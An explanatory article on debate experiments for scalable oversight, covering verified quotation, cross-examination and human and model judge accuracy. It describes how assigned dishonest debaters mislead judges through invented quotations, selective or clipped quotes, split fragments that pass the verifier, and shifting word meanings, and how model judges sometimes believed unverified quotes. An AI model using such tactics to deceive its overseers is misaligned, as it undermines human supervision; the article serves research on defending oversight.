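# Cross-examination and verified quotation in language-model debate experiments

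## What is a debate between language models, and why would a judge need checks on it?

In AI safety research, a debate is a procedure in which two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question and a less knowledgeable judge decides which answer to accept. The debaters are usually two copies of the same language model, though some experiments use people. Researchers study debate as a way for humans or weaker models to supervise systems with knowledge they lack.

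*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes the transcript of one such debate. The debaters had read a science-fiction spy story called "The Cool War" and the judge had not. The question was why a Russian agent named Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater answered that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The other answered that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own scheme, and quoted the sentence in which he drops the Cubans' invoice on the front seat of a stolen car. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

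Both quotations are genuine. The answer key marks the scapegoat answer as correct, so a real line, spoken by the right character in the right scene, supports the wrong answer. A judge who could read the story would find the right answer in half an hour, but this judge saw only what the two debaters chose to reveal.

The experimenters give the correct answer to one debater, called the honest debater, and the incorrect answer to the other, called the dishonest debater. The labels refer only to this assignment, so they still apply if the honest debater misreads the story or the dishonest debater never writes a false sentence.

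### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Training AI systems on human approval relies on a person recognising a good answer on seeing it. The researchers were worried that this stops working when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to find. They suggested having a second AI system look for the flaw and letting the first one reply.

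In the game they described, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing against each other repeatedly, as Go programs do. After training, the user can skip the debate and take the opening answer from an agent that has learned to expect an attack on whatever it says.

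Their example is choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali because it is warmer, and he seems to be winning. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the traveller had not thought of. Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the work, compares this to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury. The debate can stay short because the agents follow one line of dispute until they reach something the judge can assess, instead of listing every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

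Arithmetic gives a cleaner example. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below a very large number. The judge can't count them. But Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. Soon they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

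Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory. They model the judge as a fast (polynomial-time) check $H$. Alone, the judge can settle questions of the form $H(q)$, which make up the class P. If one agent supplies evidence $x$, the judge can settle $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$, the class NP. A second agent who may answer with any $y$ extends this to $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$, and each further turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this only as an analogy. Human judges are not polynomial-time algorithms, and real debaters don't play perfectly.

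The case for debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, telling the truth is the best way to win, so training a system to win also trains it to be truthful. Otherwise, the same training produces a skilled liar. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They note that it could fail because judges may believe whatever they already believed or may be unable to follow the argument.

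They also briefly mention a condition for questions about material too large to show the judge, such as a huge image or a long document. The agents reveal small pieces of the material, and debate only works if they can't lie about what those pieces contain. Two people can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin. Quotation checking applies this condition to text.

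Later experiments changed the rules of the game. In the original, the agents pick their own answers and may agree. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that one debater always had the correct one. (Irving and colleagues did the same in their small experiments, reasoning that if an honest debater can beat any liar, a system trained to win would end up honest.) Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses, because people who argue for the right answer sometimes misread the story. They also let the judge comment and ask questions between rounds, which makes the debate interactive; in a static debate, the judge only reads the transcript.

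### A story the judge cannot read

An experimenter testing whether debate helps needs questions that the judge can't answer but someone else can, so that the judge's decisions can be marked. The usual solution, which Julian Michael explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is called sandwiching. Researchers test whether debate raises a non-expert to expert level, hoping that a method that closes this gap would also close the gap between experts and a superhuman system.

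The easiest way to make someone a non-expert judge is to withhold a document from them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to give debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning ability. In the experiments on stories, the debaters can read a hidden passage that the judge cannot. The judge sees the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments, and whatever they quote from the passage.

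The passages need to be fiction, or at least obscure, so that the judge can't answer from general knowledge. Michael and colleagues used public-domain science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. In 91% of the debates, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before reading any argument, so the design mostly kept them from relying on general knowledge. The experiment also had to prevent judges from reading the whole story through the debaters' quotations. Each debater got 750 characters per turn and could use at most 250 of them for quotation, so a round could reveal about 1.8% of the story. Each extra round a judge requested slightly reduced that judge's score.

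The questions come from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test reading comprehension over long texts. They paid freelance writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, to read a whole text and write ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other people then tried the questions. Some had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a keyword, then 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Others had no time limit. A question went into the difficult half of the dataset, QuALITY-HARD, if most of the hurried readers got it wrong. Writers earned a bonus for questions that the unhurried readers got right and the hurried readers got wrong, so they had a reason to avoid questions that a keyword search could answer.

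Michael and colleagues narrowed the questions further, keeping only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and dropping those that needed just a sentence or two of context, because a debater could end such a debate with a single quotation. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and also kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Both teams cut the four options to the correct answer and the "best distractor", which is the wrong option that unhurried readers had picked as the most tempting.

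The weakness of this design is that the judge lacks only a document. A person who faces a much more capable system may also be worse at reasoning or easier to persuade, and hiding a short story doesn't reproduce that. Some recent work therefore drops the hidden passage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue in front of less capable models and people without the relevant expertise, with no secret text on either side. This may be closer to the real problem, but it leaves no fixed text against which software could check a quotation.

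### What to compare a judge with

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives 50%.

A judge's accuracy means little without a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the accuracy of a judge who gets no help and sees only the question and the two answers, which Khan and colleagues call the naive judge. This judge should score about 50%. If the score is well above that, either the wording of the answers hints at which is correct or, when the judge is a language model, the story was in its training data. The latter is a serious possibility because the stories are freely available online. The upper reference point is the accuracy of a judge who has the full text. Khan and colleagues tested language models in that role but not people. For people, they used a figure from Pang and colleagues,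 whose readers answered 89% of QuALITY-HARD questions correctly without time pressure. They treat this as a lower bound because their own questions had passed a stricter filter.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with a condition they introduced and named consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, and that answer is correct half of the time. The judge knows this and may ask questions. To keep the amount of text equal, they gave the consultant twice the space of a single debater. A judge who believed every consultant, or none, would score 50%, so doing better requires telling honest consultants from dishonest ones.

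Researchers compare debate with consultancy because consultancy is a worst-case version of a problem in how companies commonly train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, the model learns to sound truthful. In consultancy, a single expert advises a non-expert, with no one to object, and argues for the wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary assistant is presumably right more often than that and doesn't set out to defend falsehoods. If debate beats consultancy, that is evidence that an opponent helps when the adviser can't be trusted, but weaker evidence that debate would beat asking an ordinary assistant.

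Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, since the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) separates these differences with a "double consultancy", in which two experts write their cases independently and the judge reads both. If debate does no better than double consultancy, any advantage it has over ordinary consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals. The original version is still widely used. Carro and colleagues adopted it, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports it alongside a judge who answers alone.

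### How to mislead a judge who cannot look

In an invented story, a lighthouse keeper called Ines puts out her lamp one night to hide the harbour from a raiding ship. The dishonest debater has to argue that she put it out because she was running out of oil.

The crudest method is to invent a quotation. The dishonest debater writes that Ines tells her brother, "There is oil for one more hour," though nobody in the story says this. The honest debater can object that the line doesn't exist, but the judge can't see the story to check. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater with no check on quotations could write a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Verification is meant to prevent this. Software searches the hidden passage for the quoted words and marks them as genuine for the judge if it finds them.

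Now suppose the story does contain the sentence "The tank was down to its last inch that morning," and that a supply boat fills the tank at noon. The debater quotes the sentence and leaves out the boat. The words are in the story, so the quotation is marked as verified, and the mark may make things worse by lending authority to a misleading case. This is selective quotation, and Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States works in much the same way. Software that matches words can't detect the omission. Correcting it takes someone who knows about the boat and wants the judge to hear about it, such as an opposing debater who has read the story and is trying to win. A dishonest consultant has no such opponent, so the judge would have to guess that there was a boat before asking about it. Even in a debate, the omission may go uncorrected, because the honest debater has to notice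 it and have enough room left to quote the missing line.

The third method needs no quotation. The dishonest debater claims that the oil was "low". The honest debater quotes the passage about the supply boat. The dishonest debater explains that "low" meant below the reserve that the harbour rules require, which may well be true even after the delivery. The honest debater asks why a breach of the rules would make anyone put out a lamp, and the dishonest debater replies that a keeper who is low on oil can't keep a lamp burning. Each reply sounds reasonable by itself, but the meaning of "low" has changed twice.

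*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describes a version of debate with cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other and can show the answers to the judge. In this example, the honest debater would ask whether "low" means that the lamp would have gone out before dawn. If the answer is yes, the supply boat refutes it, and if the answer is no, Ines had no reason to touch the lamp. Questions from the judge would probably be less precise, because a judge who has never read the story may not know which word to ask about.

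## How is a quotation checked, and does the check stop fabricated ones?

Verified quotations are the only part of a debate that the judge doesn't have to take on trust, but the check doesn't stop a debater from inventing a quotation. In the main experiment with language models, an invented quotation stays in the transcript with a warning label and can still sway the judge. Protection therefore depends on the software labeling the quotation correctly and the judge acting on the label.

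Khan and colleagues cite an earlier project, *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), which used verified quotations to support a model's answer. A debate is harder to judge because the judge gets quotations from the same text in support of opposite answers, and all of them may be genuine.

### The two main tools

Michael and colleagues collected their debates at New York University between February and August 2023, mostly with human debaters. The interface highlights certified quotations in yellow so the judge knows they are verbatim. A debater can quote up to 250 characters a turn, or roughly 45 words.

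The judge's screen also has a side panel that lists the quotations used so far in the order they appear in the story. The experimenters added it to help judges keep track of long debates, but it also gives them information that neither debater chose to reveal. Suppose that, in the lighthouse story, the honest debater quotes the arrival of the supply boat and the dishonest debater quotes the line about the nearly empty tank. The panel would show that the tank was low before the boat came, even if the dishonest debater implied the reverse.

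Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, so their quotation-checking tool works on tags that the debaters write into their own text.

1. The experimenters tell the debater to put every direct quotation between a pair of tags, and warn it that an external fact checker will verify them.
2. Once the debater has written its argument, the software removes the punctuation from the quotation and from the story and puts both into lower case.
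3. The software searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it replaces the tags with new ones that mean "verified". If it doesn't, the new tags mean "unverified". Words in ordinary quotation marks, without tags, never go through the search and stay as they are.

Both debaters see the labels in later rounds and can use them. Their instructions say that the judge will deduct for unverified quotations, and that they should point out when an opponent has offered no direct quotations. The limit of 150 words per argument covers both quotations and commentary, so a debater that quotes more has less room to explain. If the software cuts off an overlong argument mid-quotation, it closes the tag so that the quoted words it kept can still be checked.

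A model judge reads the tags along with an explanation of what they mean. Its instructions say that unverified quotations "should not be trusted" and that words in plain quotation marks count as unverified. They repeat the warning just before the judge decides. Human judges saw colours instead, with verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. (Anyone comparing screenshots from the two experiments should note that yellow meant "genuine" in Michael and colleagues' interface.)

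*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier tool similar to Khan and colleagues'. The debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2, and each debater made a single speech without seeing the other's. The software compared quotations with the passage using a regular expression, a search for a text pattern. Radhakrishnan calls the check "somewhat strict" and says that a harmless copying error got the same unverified label as a fabrication. The judge's instructions were much the same as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

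Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much a debater could quote. A debater could have ruined the experiment by quoting the whole passage, which would have made the judge an expert. Radhakrishnan watched for this during training and planned to penalise it, but the amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to debate with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues and also distinguished verified quotations from the rest of the text.

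### Four quotations from one passage

Suppose that the lighthouse story contains these four sentences:

> The tank was down to its last inch that morning. The supply boat came at noon, and Ines no longer feared that the lamp would run dry before dawn. After dark she counted eleven sails beyond the reef. She put out the lamp and told her brother to keep away from the window.

The dishonest debater has to argue that Ines put out the lamp because she was running out of oil, and tries four quotations. The table shows the result Khan and colleagues' matching rule would give for each.

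| Quotation | How it relates to the passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "the lamp would run dry before dawn" | Exact, from the middle of a sentence | Verified |
| "The tank was down to the last inch that morning" | Slightly altered: "the" replaces "its" | Unverified |
| "The tank was down to its last inch … She put out the lamp" | Two genuine fragments joined together | Unverified |
| "There is oil for one more hour" | Invented | Unverified |

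The invented line fails the check, as it should. The altered line also fails, although it means the same as the original. The software removes differences in capitals and commas before it searches, but a single wrong word breaks the match.

If the software allowed one changed word, the altered line would pass. But a quotation that changed "that morning" to "that evening" would also pass, and that would move the nearly empty tank to after the supply boat's visit. Requiring an exact match produces more false alarms but lets through fewer changes that matter.

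The joined quotation fails because the passage doesn't contain "its last inch she put out the lamp" as an unbroken string. The debater can easily get round this by putting each fragment in its own pair of tags. Both fragments then match, and the judge reads two verified quotations in a row, one about a nearly empty tank and one about Ines putting out the lamp. Nothing in the story connects them, but a judge who can't see the sentences in between may well assume that the first led to the second.

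The only quotation in the table that passes is also the most misleading. The story says that Ines "no longer feared that the lamp would run dry before dawn", but the debater quotes only "the lamp would run dry before dawn". A match proves only that the words occur in the passage, not that they mean there what the debater says they mean or that they support the debater's answer.

The matching rule leaves other gaps. It doesn't check who is speaking, so a debater can attribute an unreliable character's line to the heroine. Because the software strips out question marks, a debater can also quote a character's question as if it were a statement. The software can't detect either error, but an opponent who has read the story can object.

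Debaters in real debates also quote genuine words that don't support their case. Arnesen and colleagues reproduce a debate about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One debater, assigned the answer that they hope to make money, quotes the grandfather's complaint about their vehicle, "It's these '23 models". The debater says this supports its answer because the family is dissatisfied with a commercial purchase. Even if every word is in the story, a complaint about a vehicle doesn't show why the family set out.

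### How often did models make quotations up?

In the winter of 2023–24, Khan and colleagues counted the verified, unverified and untagged quotations in debates between copies of the same model on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater in their tournament, used mostly verified quotations. Claude 2.1 quoted more often but in shorter pieces, and a larger share of its quotations failed the check. Weaker debaters also repeated the same quotation more often.

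The "unverified" category is too broad to measure fabrication because it includes quotations in which a debater merely wrote "the" for "its". Khan and colleagues therefore estimated fabrication separately using n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. They counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and had an n-gram similarity of zero to the story. By this measure too, GPT-4-Turbo fabricated less than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

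The estimate probably misses many fabrications, because it counts only long quotations with zero similarity to the passage. "There is oil for one more hour" is invented, but at seven words it is too short to count. The debater could lengthen it to "There is oil for one more hour, she told her brother". If *n* is three, this version still doesn't count, because it shares the run "told her brother" with the passage and its similarity is therefore above zero. The measure can also wrongly count a long paraphrase that a debater has put inside tags, which is careless but not a fabrication.

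The ranking of models is more useful than any exact count, but it doesn't establish that better debaters are more honest. Stronger debaters might have had cleaner quotations for at least three reasons, and the counts are not enough to distinguish between them.

One possible explanation is that the check worked. A debater counts as "stronger" here if it wins more often in front of a model judge, and the experimenters had told that judge not to trust unverified quotations. A debater that invented its evidence would lose more debates for that reason alone. Khan and colleagues suggest something like this when they say GPT-4-Turbo's verified quotations are probably one reason for its success.

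Another is competence. The stories are about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the debater has to reproduce a sentence from one of them word for word. A more capable model is presumably better at this whether or not its quotations are checked.

The third is selection. Khan and colleagues strengthened many of their debaters with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several versions of an argument and another model picks the most persuasive. The software had already labelled the quotations in each version, and the picking model had a prompt similar to the judge's, so drafts with fabricated evidence had a good chance of being discarded before the judge saw them. Consistent with this, every base model used more verified quotations on average when the experimenters added best-of-N sampling or a second method, in which a critic model comments on the draft and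 the debater revises it. The critic was meant to catch inexact or untagged quotations, among other things, but it sometimes misquoted the story itself, which Khan and colleagues list as something to improve.

If selection caused much of the reduction, the judge still benefits from seeing fewer fabricated quotations, but the result doesn't show that the model has become less likely to write them.

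Arnesen and colleagues' training results address that question more directly, because training changes the model itself. After training to win debates, their model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. When they trained a consultant to persuade the same judge with no opponent, it used 70% fewer quotations, though this drop was barely statistically significant. They suggest that unsupported claims are easier to spot when the judge can compare them with an opponent's better-supported speech. If so, the opponent gives the model a reason to quote, in addition to any the check provides.

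These figures count quoted words and don't measure how many quotations are fabricated. Quoting more also doesn't always mean giving more evidence. For example, the fully trained model quoted the grandfather's complaint about the vehicle.

All these debaters were models from 2023 and early 2024, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a current model would misquote a story. Khan and colleagues also point out that the models they tested had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and that debate may work differently with a model that sets out to deceive. If such a model knew that software was checking its quotations, it might not invent any. It could instead use the split fragments or the clipped sentence from the lighthouse story, since the software would label either one "verified".

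### Did judges act on the labels?

The software labelled quotations as verified or unverified, but the labels didn't automatically affect a model judge's verdict. With the first instructions that Khan and colleagues wrote, the judge gave unverified quotations just as much weight as verified ones.

The researchers tested whether the judge relied on the verification labels by editing finished transcripts for 150 questions. In some versions, they relabeled one side's verified quotations as unverified without changing the words. If the judge relied on the labels, its accuracy should have risen when the dishonest debater's quotations were relabeled and fallen when the honest debater's were. Under the first instructions, its accuracy hardly changed.

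Khan and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to explain the quotation system more explicitly, and told the judge to consider in its reasoning whether it could trust each argument based on verified quotations. The same edits then had the expected effect, with accuracy high when the dishonest debater's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the honest debater's were.

In this test, the judge discounted real quotations that had a false warning attached. Nothing else in the transcript had changed, so this is good evidence that the label itself influenced the judge. It also shows that the judge was following the label and not spotting fabrications independently. An honest debater who miscopies one word of a decisive sentence could therefore have the quotation flagged and discounted.

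Even with the better instructions, the model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to. Khan and colleagues list this among the judges' biases as "sycophancy", but don't report how often it happened. Anyone who builds a debate system with a model judge should probably repeat the relabelling test on that judge, because correct labels don't help if the judge ignores them.

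An experiment could instead delete unverified quotations before the judge reads the debate, so that the judge isn't tempted to believe them. But this would also remove lines the honest debater had miscopied, and it would keep the judge from learning that one side had been making things up. If the text stays visible, the judge can at least ask about it, and Khan and colleagues' instructions for model judges who question the debaters suggest doing so.

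For human judges, false alarms seem to have been a minor problem. In Khan and colleagues' main human test, 161 of 953 judgments were wrong, and the researchers read every wrong one to find out why. An honest adviser's unverified quotation contributed to 3% of the errors in consultancy and to none of those in debate. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo, which rarely misquoted, so a model that misquoted more often might have caused more of these errors.

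A warning on a false quotation doesn't help a judge who trusts a consultant without asking for quotations. In 14% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge had gone along with a dishonest consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

### What happened without quotations

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotation system contributes to judge accuracy. They ran an ablation, which removes part of a system to see what changes. Debaters could only argue in one version, could only quote in another, and could do both in the standard version. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, and as a debater or consultant it chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

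The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. This was true in both debate and consultancy.

Khan and colleagues expected the poor result for arguments alone, since a debater that never has to quote the story can lie more easily. The debates in this version still had an honest debater who had read the story and could contradict every lie, but that didn't make up for the missing evidence. If one debater says that the supply boat came and the other says that it didn't, a judge with no access to the story has little to go on except style.

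However, removing quotations takes away both the judge's assurance that certain words are genuine and the words themselves, which may contain the answer. To measure the value of the check by itself, an experimenter would have to compare the standard version with one that lets debaters quote freely but hides the labels. This ablation's three versions don't include that one. The relabelling test shows that the labels affected a model judge's verdict, but not how many more questions the judge got right because of them.

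Khan and colleagues report that adding any ordinary prose to the quotations made the dishonest side more persuasive, which is more surprising because one would expect an explanation to help. Prose may let the dishonest debater put a misleading interpretation on a real quotation. In the lighthouse story, the debater could quote the line about the last inch of oil and explain that Ines was a cautious keeper who wouldn't risk the rest. Without prose, the debater would have to find lines that make the wrong answer look right by themselves, in a story that supports the right one, while the honest debater could just quote the line about the eleven sails.

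A less interesting possible reason is that the judge read more of the story, since a transcript made up entirely of quotations can fit more of it into the same number of words. If the story was in GPT-4-Turbo's training data, a long verbatim extract might also have helped the judge recall a plot that it couldn't recall from the question alone, which wouldn't be possible for a person who had never read the story.

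The quotation-only version is close to an older kind of debate. In work by Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), as Khan and colleagues describe it, debaters could only extract relevant statements from a source text, not write their own arguments. Fabrication isn't possible under this rule because every statement comes from the source. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments despite the lower accuracy because people find a debate with explanations more natural to read and because it is closer to how people use language models.

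The human judges always had the quotation tool, in both debate and consultancy, so its effect on their accuracy can't be separated from the effect of the debate. Partway through the trials, 16 of the 21 judges filled in a questionnaire, and 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. Those judges would presumably do worse without quotations, but the questionnaire doesn't measure how much worse. It is also unclear whether people would do better with quotations alone, as GPT-4-Turbo did. A human judge might find disconnected extracts from an unfamiliar story hard to follow, and might need the arguments to see why they matter.

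## How accurate did human judges become when they could not read the source?

In the first debate experiments with these stories, in 2022, human judges who read arguments for both answers did no better than judges who saw only excerpts from the story. Judges did much better in two experiments from 2023 and early 2024, which hid the story from them completely. But those experiments instead compared judges who had two opposed advisers with judges who had one.

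### Arguments that added nothing

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue about QuALITY stories. A writer read the story, argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, and highlighted one to three supporting excerpts in the text, each up to 250 characters long. The highlighting ensured that every excerpt was genuine, like a verified quotation. Writers earned a bonus of 50 cents when a judge picked a wrong answer they had argued for and 10 cents when a judge picked a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

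The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look at the whole story, usually about 5,000 words. They had only the story in one condition, the story and excerpts in another, and the story, excerpts and arguments in the last. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story, showing what the writer had left out on either side. In the lighthouse story, clicking on the line about the nearly empty tank would have revealed the supply boat.

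Judges with only the story answered between 62.5% and 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the experimenters chose the wrong answer. With the excerpts added, they answered between 72.3% and 74.0% correctly, and with the arguments as well, between 67.7% and 71.7%. So the excerpts helped, and the arguments seem to have either made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly.

Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. These judges were about as accurate as those who used the arguments.

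Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had produced them independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments, with new excerpts as support. They also replaced the hurried crowd workers with the better half of 32 judges they had tried out. These judges had five minutes per judgement, again had access to the story, and could abstain if they were unsure.

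The counter-arguments didn't make judges more accurate either. Judges who saw only the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Judges who also saw the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. After the counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the experimenters changed the scoring to favor abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong a little over 13% of the time with or without arguments. No difference between judging with arguments and judging without them was statistically significant.

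These are fairly convincing null results on whether arguments help a judge who already has relevant excerpts and can look things up. But a judge who can search the story has little reason to rely on someone else's account of it. Neither experiment included a judge with a single adviser, so neither could show whether an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest adviser.

### Scoring a judge who can't look

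Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the New York University debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. All of them both debated and judged, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story. The judge decided when to end each session and then gave a probability for each answer.

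The experimenters scored that probability with the formula

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Before any charge for extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores about −0.15, and one who gives the wrong answer 90% scores about −3.3.

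Under this rule, judges do best by reporting what they really believe. If a judge thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% gives an expected score of about −0.88, while exaggerating to 90% lowers it to about −1.10 because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The penalty for extra rounds doesn't change this, since it doesn't depend on the probability reported. It is also small enough that, by Michael and colleagues' calculation, a judge who is 90% sure gains by continuing if another round would raise that to just 92%.

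The experiment consisted of 413 sessions in 2023. All the judges were human, but in some sessions the debaters or consultants were copies of GPT-4.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
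| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human advisers, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). The experimenters estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some QuALITY questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. They based this estimate on the debaters, who had read the stories and rated each official answer after the debate, and they assumed a 50% chance of a correct judgment on ambiguous questions. The real limit could be higher, since debaters and judges can sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind even when they disagree with it.

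Judges saw, on average, only 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in human consultancies before deciding. The consultancy judges saw more of the text but were less accurate, so it is hard to attribute debate's advantage to the amount of evidence.

With GPT-4, the experiment found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. Judges in consultancy were right 80% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 was a bad liar, and judges who caught it lying knew which answer to pick. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It gave judges about a third as much new quoted text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

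### Were the judges right to be confident?

Calibration error measures how far judges' confidence differs from their accuracy. The experimenters grouped the final judgements by confidence, in steps of ten percentage points, and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. An error of 0.11 means that the two differed by 11 points on average. Judges were better calibrated in human debates than in the other conditions, but they were still overconfident at the top of the scale, where they were right 88% of the time when at least 95% confident.

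By average score, most judges gained little from hearing the arguments. A judge who hears no arguments and says 50% scores −1. The average judge did worse than that in every condition except human debate, despite picking the right answer at least 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, which subtracts up to 0.2 over four rounds and so accounts for most or all of the shortfall. Even in human debates, the average judge scored only 0.11 higher than a judge who heard no arguments.

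For training an AI system on such verdicts, the judge's calibration matters about as much as their accuracy. A judge who is wrong 16% of the time but tends to be unsure in those cases can pass the doubtful ones to someone else. If the judge is just as sure of the wrong verdicts as the correct ones, the errors enter the training data.

### The same test with better AI debaters

Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with human judges in the winter of 2023–24, using GPT-4-Turbo for every debater and consultant. They hired 30 people through an annotation company and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the correct answers afterwards. They then set harder questions, withheld the answers, and kept the 21 judges who agreed most with the others and wrote the clearest explanations. (They didn't select on accuracy, because an overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have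 an answer key to select with. When they checked later, accuracy would have given a very similar ranking.)

The main test produced 953 judgements on 47 questions. Every debate and consultancy lasted three rounds. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The gap was statistically significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048).

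Judges with no help got 60% right, 28 points below the 88% scored with debate. This difference is a rough estimate of debate's effect, because the no-help figure comes from a separate experiment in January 2024, with 480 judgements on 24 other questions. The 60% score also suggests that the wording of some answers revealed whether they were right.

These judges' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They reported it in steps of five percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. When Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement from the static debates with a confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. This implies that the judges were right on about 77% of the discarded questions, even though their stated confidence on those was below 75%. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy at every confidence cut-off.

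The judges in this experiment tended to be underconfident, while those of Michael and colleagues were overconfident when they felt surest. Training may explain some of the difference, because Khan and colleagues had their judges spend an hour or two on a calibration game before the main experiments. Their scale also stopped at 95%, which prevented the most extreme overconfidence. If training is the reason, overseers can learn calibration quickly, and the earlier judges' overconfidence is weaker evidence about debate itself.

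Combining judges helped even more. Several people judged each question in each condition. When the researchers added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The software had generated a new transcript for every judge, so combining six verdicts also meant combining six debates. The researchers leave open whether the gain came from averaging out careless judges or weak debates.

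### Why did the later judges do better?

The experiments that produced null results in 2022 differ from the later ones that produced positive results in too many ways to single out one explanation. Four of the differences seem plausible explanations, and the later data make some less likely than others.

Unlike Parrish and colleagues' judges, Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters. This probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Khan and colleagues' judges were just as accurate when they only read the transcript.

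The later debates were also longer. Michael and colleagues think it matters that their debates could always go on for another round, since a debater who might have to answer for a lie has less reason to tell it. Khan and colleagues got high accuracy with exactly three rounds, so a debate doesn't need to be open-ended, though it may still need more than one reply.

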